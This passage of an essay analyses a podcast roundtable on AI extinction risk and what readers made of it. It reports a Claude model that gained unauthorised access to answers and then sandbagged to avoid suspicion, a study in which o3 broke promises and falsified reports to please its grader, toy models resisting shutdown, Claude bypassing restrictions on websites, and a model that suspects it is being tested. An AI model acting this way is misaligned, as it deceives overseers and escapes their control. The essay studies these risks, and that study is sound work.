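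Aaronson had a different reason to expect more than one chance. If GPT-10 were the first hostile superintelligence, GPT-9 would already be in wide use, and people could use it to defend themselves. Yudkowsky asked, "Why does GPT-9 work with humans instead of with GPT-10?" Aaronson admitted that it might not, but he did not regard that as certain. He said Yudkowsky's certainty was the one place where he got "off the train", and Marcus also disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point.

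Marcus thought researchers could practise on weaker systems, in simulations or sealed-off environments. He suggested, off the cuff, that they might study sociopaths, who are often bright and don't share most people's values. Yudkowsky asked how an honest person with an IQ of 70 would outwit a sociopath with an IQ of 130. Marcus said the comparison was unfair because many people with IQs of 150 could work on the problem together.

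Aaronson and Marcus doubted that humanity would get only one try. They could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that a single try would probably end in disaster without moving closer to his forecast.

Hughes was right that bad behaviour would show up in systems too weak to do great harm. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that, in controlled tests, several companies' leading models showed behaviour consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

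That case gives some support to each side. The model hid what it had done, as Yudkowsky would expect, but hid it badly enough that researchers found out. Such cases can't show how many others went unnoticed. Hiding one act of cheating is also different from waiting years to seize power, and none of this evidence shows a model doing that.

Aaronson's picture of closely matched systems has also held up fairly well, since two companies proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day. But the Riemann proof came from a model that Anthropic had not released, so the public did not have the strongest AI. The near-tie also does not answer Yudkowsky's question about GPT-9's loyalties.

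### Does training instil values or knowledge of what raters want?

Hughes raised this subject by asking whether thousands of people were already making ChatGPT more aligned, since it asks users whether an answer was helpful and changes as a result. He called the question possibly stupid. Aaronson said that such votes did feed into training, but that a bigger step had come earlier, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which hundreds of contractors judged whether tens of thousands of answers were helpful, offensive or dangerous.

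In the usual form of RLHF, developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any answer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them so that no person has to read each one, and an automatic procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. However, this procedure rewards answers without direct access to why the model gave them.

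Marcus had called GPT-4 amoral. Aaronson qualified this, saying that RLHF had given the model at least a semblance of morality. He said Yudkowsky would regard that semblance as a "fig leaf" once an AI became powerful enough. Marcus agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, saying "It's pretty fig-leafy." Aaronson considered the question open.

Marcus cited jailbreaking as evidence. Aaronson found many cases morally ambiguous even for a human, such as a request for help with a realistic play about someone who builds a bomb. Marcus replied that Hollywood screenwriters know to suggest bomb-making without giving the recipe, and that GPT-4 didn't really understand this limit. Yudkowsky expected developers to fix this, since a smarter model would understand what its operators wanted. He wanted to know whether a model trained to please its operators where they could see its behaviour would also do what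 they wanted where they couldn't.

That is hard to answer with ordinary tests, because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score will both be honest as long as honesty scores well. The experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the short version that Højmark and colleagues published in July 2026, tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic program that scores its work.

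The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate.

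The training had to include both the grader's preference and the leadership's conflicting one. A model that learns only that its grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. When the grader and the leadership disagree, the model has to choose between them. The researchers put the beliefs into the training because a model that reads such a claim in a prompt may disbelieve it or suspect a test.

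Each copy then had a programming task that it could finish only with a forbidden tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. Højmark and colleagues counted how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

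The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. The belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though that copy also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The team also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions were increasingly likely to follow the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less from version to version. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in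 general.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models with known leanings. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained one open model to cheat on programming tests. The grader's preference shifted that model's coding style by 33 percentage points before the training and by 86 after it. The result was less clear for a model the team had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

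These results favour Yudkowsky's account of what training can do. The late version could identify what honesty required, but whether it was honest depended largely on what it predicted would score well. However, the grader was a program that marks code, whereas RLHF relies on human judgements. OpenAI had also left out the safety training it would normally add. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short tasks, and they can't exclude side effects from the invented documents. Their results show that training can produce a model that acts to score well, but not that training must do so or that the finished o3 behaved this way.

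### Would a warning lead anyone to stop?

Aaronson hoped that looking inside a network might reveal that a model was lying. If the method worked and the lie detector went off, Yudkowsky asked, "Now what?" Aaronson said people would then have a warning bell. Yudkowsky asked what they would do next, and whether the world could shut down AI research past that point.

Aaronson didn't know, but thought a clear experiment would make it much more likely. Yudkowsky said toy models had already shown that a robot which plans far ahead will resist being switched off. Aaronson expected people to dismiss these as just toy models. Yudkowsky expected that even when the warning was real, people would make the excuse that they had to keep building AI that sometimes lied to them or China would get ahead. Marcus shared that fear and thought it entirely possible that "we will screw ourselves".

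Aaronson also mentioned attempts to make AutoGPT copy itself, gain power and cause havoc. He said it was "pretty ineffective" so far, but he expected that to change. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

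A warning led Anthropic to stop one way of testing its models, without a law or treaty to force it, but the company went on developing them. Six weeks later it had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called that proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named in advance over three decades. Aaronson had wanted developers to choose their alarms beforehand so that everyone could agree when one went off. People had named this one beforehand, but nobody had committed to doing anything when the proof came.

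Warning signs may also fail to appear. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This makes a good result harder to interpret, because the testers wanted to know how the model acts when it thinks the situation is real. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

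OpenAI's leaders came closer to Aaronson's idea on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without first showing adequate safeguards. Unlike Yudkowsky's treaty, which would have capped AI everywhere at the level of GPT-4 and might have lowered the cap over time, these limits would rise as safeguards improved and would depend on competitors agreeing to them. In early December the plan was still a proposal, so no laboratory had yet had to stop at a limit while a rival was catching up.

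## How Hughes frames AI, and how the roundtable was received

### What Hughes asked

Hughes came to the roundtable as a satisfied user of ChatGPT. In Aaronson's transcript, he says it "seems pretty nice" and asks Yudkowsky to argue that AI will destroy people. That put the burden of proof on Yudkowsky, and Marcus and Aaronson spent much of the next hour and a half explaining how far they agreed with him.

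Hughes then distinguished two kinds of alignment. The everyday kind is whether a technology does more good than harm. He thought smartphones and social media had partly failed that test because they had probably damaged the mental health of teenagers, especially girls. The other kind, which he called alignment with a capital A, is whether people are creating something that would view them like ants. He said this could sound like science fiction and asked the guests how real the problem was.

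The contrast prompted Yudkowsky to remark that he would accept an AI no worse than social media. He also complained that younger researchers were losing sight of the large problems because they could solve only the small ones, and would meet the large ones with "little solutions that aren't going to scale". But Hughes's two kinds of alignment are different problems rather than small and large versions of the same one. A feed that keeps teenagers scrolling may do exactly what its makers intended, so it can be aligned in the usual technical sense and still do harm. His scheme also left out an AI that faithfully serves someone with bad aims.

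Hughes's own doubts were mostly about whether AI would advance suddenly. He argued that intelligence would rise gradually, and asked the guests to picture a baby who grows, within one lifetime, into the smartest being that has ever lived. Each skill would develop at its own rate and nothing decisive would happen on any one day, so he did not see why people would have to get that person right the first time. Yudkowsky began to agree, then corrected himself and said that if only one person kept getting smarter, it would be very important to get that person right the first time, but there would be a decent chance of doing so. If he is right, gradual growth does not remove the danger. The example is reassuring mainly because the baby is human, and the speakers disagreed about whether an AI would come to care about people as most children do.

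Hughes also asked about the opposite of extinction, in which a superintelligence understood people deeply and wanted them to be happy. Yudkowsky said that making people "as happy as possible" would mean wiring up their pleasure centres. Hughes said he meant something like a parent's concern for a child. Marcus would rather have machines work on Alzheimer's disease, because people are less likely to specify that goal badly. Yudkowsky said nobody needed a superintelligence for that. Hughes replied that he was asking about machines with their own desires, which the guests had already been imagining, rather than machines given instructions. Marcus did not want machines to work out their desires without human involvement, and Hughes agreed.

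The guests did offer some views on AI's benefits in response to the question. Aaronson said he could rule out an AI that was "existentially dangerous, but also boring", because anything able to kill everyone could also help with problems such as nuclear war and climate change. Marcus replied that nobody could yet say whether even GPT-4 had done more good than harm. Yudkowsky guessed that it had done more good so far.

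Hughes's most productive question was what an AI safety researcher does all day. He said he could picture a worried climate scientist building a model to find out how far countries must cut emissions. Aaronson answered with watermarking, the lie detector and dangerous capability evaluations, the most concrete work anyone described. None of it gives governments a numerical limit, as the climate scientist's model would. The nearest equivalent was the alarm Aaronson wanted developers to choose in advance.

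Hughes was less inclined to press a guest on a premise. When Yudkowsky explained why training for ability should produce a system with goals, Hughes went straight on to his argument about gradual change. Uspring, a reader of Aaronson's blog, wondered why nobody had challenged this "central statement". Uspring thought it circular to say that people want things because wanting is an effective way of getting them. Evolution, Uspring added, could have produced both wanting and intelligence without either causing the other. Uspring also thought the claim contradicted Yudkowsky's orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. The two are compatible, because a system could need some goal to be capable without needing any particular one. The objection about evolution is stronger, and Yudkowsky's analogy with natural selection does not rebut it.

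Hughes also didn't ask how an AI would kill everyone, so Yudkowsky never had to answer Marcus's doubts with a detailed scenario. Another reader, fred, complained that Yudkowsky "just keeps saying 'we're all dead'" and thought humanity was more likely to become irrelevant and fade away over many generations.

Politics came up mainly when Marcus raised it. He mentioned regulatory capture and OpenAI's lobbying, and Hughes next asked about a benevolent superintelligence. When Marcus warned that bad actors would try to influence American elections, Yudkowsky joked that OpenAI should run the 2024 election. Hughes asked whether that was a joke, and the conversation moved on to students cheating. Hughes had told listeners that Aaronson was working at OpenAI, but nobody asked whether the company's interests affected what it said about the danger. Late in the discussion, Marcus called the political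 and social side "something we've talked about way too little".

### AI on the rest of the show

Hughes has seldom returned to the subject. In The Free Press's list of episodes from July 2023 to March 2025, the roundtable is the only one presented as mainly about AI. Two episodes from 2026 come closest. On 2 February, according to The Free Press, Hughes talked to Jamie Metzl, a former national security official who writes about the future of biotechnology, about gene editing, embryo selection and AI. The notes describe the hardest questions ahead as likely to be moral rather than technical.

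On 1 June, Hughes talked to Aman Verjee, a venture capitalist and historian of finance, in an episode called "Why You Shouldn't Be Scared of AI". Despite the title, The Free Press's notes are about financial bubbles and whether AI is one. The introduction compares AI with Dutch tulips, Victorian railways and the dot-com boom, and suggests that the usual story of irrational mania may be too simple. Whether AI is a bubble has little bearing on Yudkowsky's worries, since a technology can keep improving after its investors lose their money.

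In other episodes, AI has been one topic among many. The Free Press's notes mention deepfakes with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the coming politics of AI with political theorist Yuval Levin, and AI and the future of work in a question-and-answer episode in December 2025. In March 2026, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris discussed the biggest risks facing humanity with Hughes. The notes for that episode list Iran, jihadists with nuclear weapons and falling birth rates, but not AI. The notes give topics rather than Hughes's arguments, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind about extinction.

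### The transcript and its readers

In his introduction to the public version of Conversations with Coleman, Hughes told listeners that paying subscribers got each episode a week early and without advertisements. Aaronson then published the transcript for readers who, like him, prefer text to audio. He also quoted a reaction from Twitter: "Skipping all the bits where Aaronson talks made this almost bearable to watch."

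The post drew 92 responses, including 14 from Aaronson and four automatic notices of links from other sites. Three of the notices are for the same article in the science magazine Nautilus, "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette", which cites Aaronson on watermarking. The fourth is for a piece on AI and monetary policy whose writer was struck by a remark about how hard it is to spot GPT-4's flaws. Both pieces cite the roundtable for a particular point and are weak evidence of wider influence.

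Antoine Deleforge, a reader, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently smart AI could hide its intentions. He argued that people outside the system can inspect and change every number in the network without affecting themselves, while the AI cannot freely rewrite what it runs on. Even "lying about lying" would consist of computations that people could in principle detect. Deleforge suspected that there is a fundamental limit to how far a system can analyse and modify itself, perhaps related to Russell's paradox, the contradiction in defining the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

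This is a real advantage, but Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody could decode the numbers, not that nobody could see them. At the roundtable he predicted that researchers would keep decoding "one more little fact" about language models without ever understanding them as well as people understood a chess program in 1997. An AI may also be able to escape detection without understanding itself. If developers penalise every lie their detector finds, training will favour any lies it misses.

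Bill Benzon doubted that a language model could deceive anyone in the way Yudkowsky feared, because it carried no memory from one conversation to the next and so had no sense of what it could do. The lack of memory would make it hard for a model to follow a plan over many conversations, but a model could still deceive someone within a single task, as the Claude model that disguised its cheating later did.

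In a longer exchange, a reader called ExPhysProf argued that people could no more guess a superintelligence's aims than a chimpanzee could guess at Aaronson's interest in quantum computing. Since destroying humanity was only one of infinitely many possible aims, ExPhysProf put its probability at practically zero and thought AI far more likely to help people survive climate change. Aaronson replied that an AI might have any number of goals and get rid of people as a by-product of pursuing them. He asked how ExPhysProf had gone from complete ignorance of an AI's aims to near certainty that it would not destroy humanity, and he put the same question to Yudkowsky, who was just as sure of the opposite.

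Another reader, GullibleCynic, suggested that Yudkowsky's confidence rested on the argument that disaster is likely because far more possible goals lead to it than to human flourishing, and nobody can choose which one an AI gets. Ilio replied that picking a network at random from all possible networks would support Yudkowsky's view, but picking one from those that had passed appropriate tests would support ExPhysProf's.

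Aaronson narrowed the question further to AIs that are intelligent enough to have goals and became so by methods people know how to use, since a random network has too little intelligence to pursue anything. He distrusted anyone who claimed to know how goals are distributed in that group. This is a better objection to Yudkowsky than the charge of pessimism, because the number of possible goals matters only if training selects among them more or less at random. Ilio's condition is hard to meet, though, because Yudkowsky expected dangerous systems to pass the tests.

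The sharpest dispute was about motives. Adam Treat argued that the big technology companies were encouraging fear of AI to win regulation that would shut out competitors. Seth Finkelstein doubted this, because he thought the rules sought by people worried about extinction would violate the US Constitution and could never pass Congress. He suspected that the companies instead wanted to distract the public from rules on matters such as racism and sexism that could reduce their profits. As evidence, he cited Marcus's story about the Senate hearing, where Altman said jobs were not his greatest worry and then spoke of serious harm to the species. Marcus had told the story as an example of fairly candid testimony.

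Aaronson replied that he had met a large fraction of the people in AI safety and that they sincerely believed in the danger. He added that Altman owned no shares in OpenAI and was already rich. Treat answered with OpenAI's own statements. Its report on GPT-4 gave both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding technical details, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

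Aaronson wrote that people in alignment consider publishing such details reckless, like publishing the design of a nuclear missile, while people in AI ethics consider withholding them irresponsible. He thought OpenAI had tried to satisfy both groups and had satisfied neither. Treat accepted that some of the secrecy was sincere but thought people readily come to believe what also makes them money. He disclosed that he held shares in a company that developed open language models.

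Sutskever's remark shows that Treat is right about GPT-4's secrecy, and Aaronson's defence of his colleagues' sincerity does not answer it. But a company can gain from a warning that is both sincere and true, so arguing about motives does little to establish how dangerous AI is.

A reader named Andrew noticed that the whole debate assumed a few large companies would keep controlling AI, so governments could regulate it. He had in mind the alternative of open models, whose developers publish the models' numbers, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share them. Andrew asked what would happen if people made millions of slightly different AIs and only one had to go wrong. Open models complicate several of the guests' proposals. Yudkowsky's treaty could stop people from training new models but could not recall copies of old ones, and testing a model before release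 is of limited use if users can retrain it afterwards.

Danylo Yakymenko thought the guests were worried about the wrong threat. He wrote that people have committed the greatest evils on purpose, so the biggest threat is that powerful people will use AI to do harm. A reader called Shmi agreed that this was one of the bigger near-term dangers but said it would not cause extinction, because people more or less understand other people, even evil ones. Shmi's answer works only if extinction is the sole concern, and Marcus and Aaronson had other concerns.

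Shmi also summarized the disagreement as one over when an alarm should stop further work on making AI more capable. In Shmi's reading, Yudkowsky thought GPT-4 was already reason enough for alarm, Marcus thought GPT-4 was not even on the way to AGI, and Aaronson thought the danger was still far enough off that cautious work could continue. Shmi regretted that the conversation turned to politics just as it reached this point.

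That is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky and Aaronson. Yudkowsky wanted to stop at GPT-4, without waiting for an alarm, because nobody knew how fast abilities would increase beyond it. He did not say that GPT-4 itself was dangerous. Aaronson spoke of "unbelievably enormous error bars" and did not say that the danger was far off. The turn to politics was also hard to avoid, since an alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. ExPhysProf doubted that anyone would, citing Britain and France in the early 1930s and the slow response to climate change. Aaronson answered that if people were likely to be complacent, there was all the more reason to rouse them.

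JimV gave up about halfway through the transcript, complaining that it was repetitive and that podcasts are a poor way to work through complicated questions, even with experts. Parts of the transcript support this. Marcus interrupted Yudkowsky as he was listing reasons why humanity might not get unlimited retries, and Yudkowsky later had to ask to finish his point. Aaronson and Treat, by contrast, were writing, so they could quote documents and answer each other line by line.

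Others liked the conversation's tone. Qwerty praised Hughes as "a calm coherent thinker", and a reader called starspawn0 contrasted the episode with a recent quarrel on Twitter. In that quarrel, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had reported that GPT-4 correctly answered three examples from a paper claiming that it could not reason. Marcus called the post a perfect example of what was wrong with the culture of AI, then apologised when Howard objected. Aaronson sided with Howard and said he had never liked the kind of discussion Twitter encourages.

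### Yudkowsky on other podcasts

Yudkowsky gave two other long interviews in 2023 whose transcripts circulated on online forums. On Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, the hosts began much as Hughes did, by asking whether a friendly and useful ChatGPT was anything to worry about. Yudkowsky also gave them the detailed scenario that Hughes never asked for, in which a superintelligence tricks people into making microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment. The hosts had no counterargument ready. One of them, Ryan Sean Adams, said he left the recording shaken and compared it to hearing from a doctor that an illness is terminal. On Hughes's podcast, Marcus and Aaronson disputed Yudkowsky's certainty as soon as he expressed it, but listeners heard less of his reasoning.

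Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers and historians, debated Yudkowsky one-on-one for much longer than the roundtable lasted. In the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel wrote that he spent four hours trying to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. Patel suggested that a model trained on human writing might start out with something like human psychology, an argument that never came up at the roundtable. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character does not become that character, and that a model learns to imitate everyone on the internet rather than to be any one of them.

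A forum user who shared the Patel interview found it a more efficient introduction to Yudkowsky's views than his own posts. The user hoped Yudkowsky would next debate more knowledgeable opponents, and suggested the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun. Hughes's roundtable set Yudkowsky against two people who knew the field well, but neither thought the danger was imaginary. Cowen appeared on Hughes's show in March 2026, when the question about AI was whether it was a bubble.
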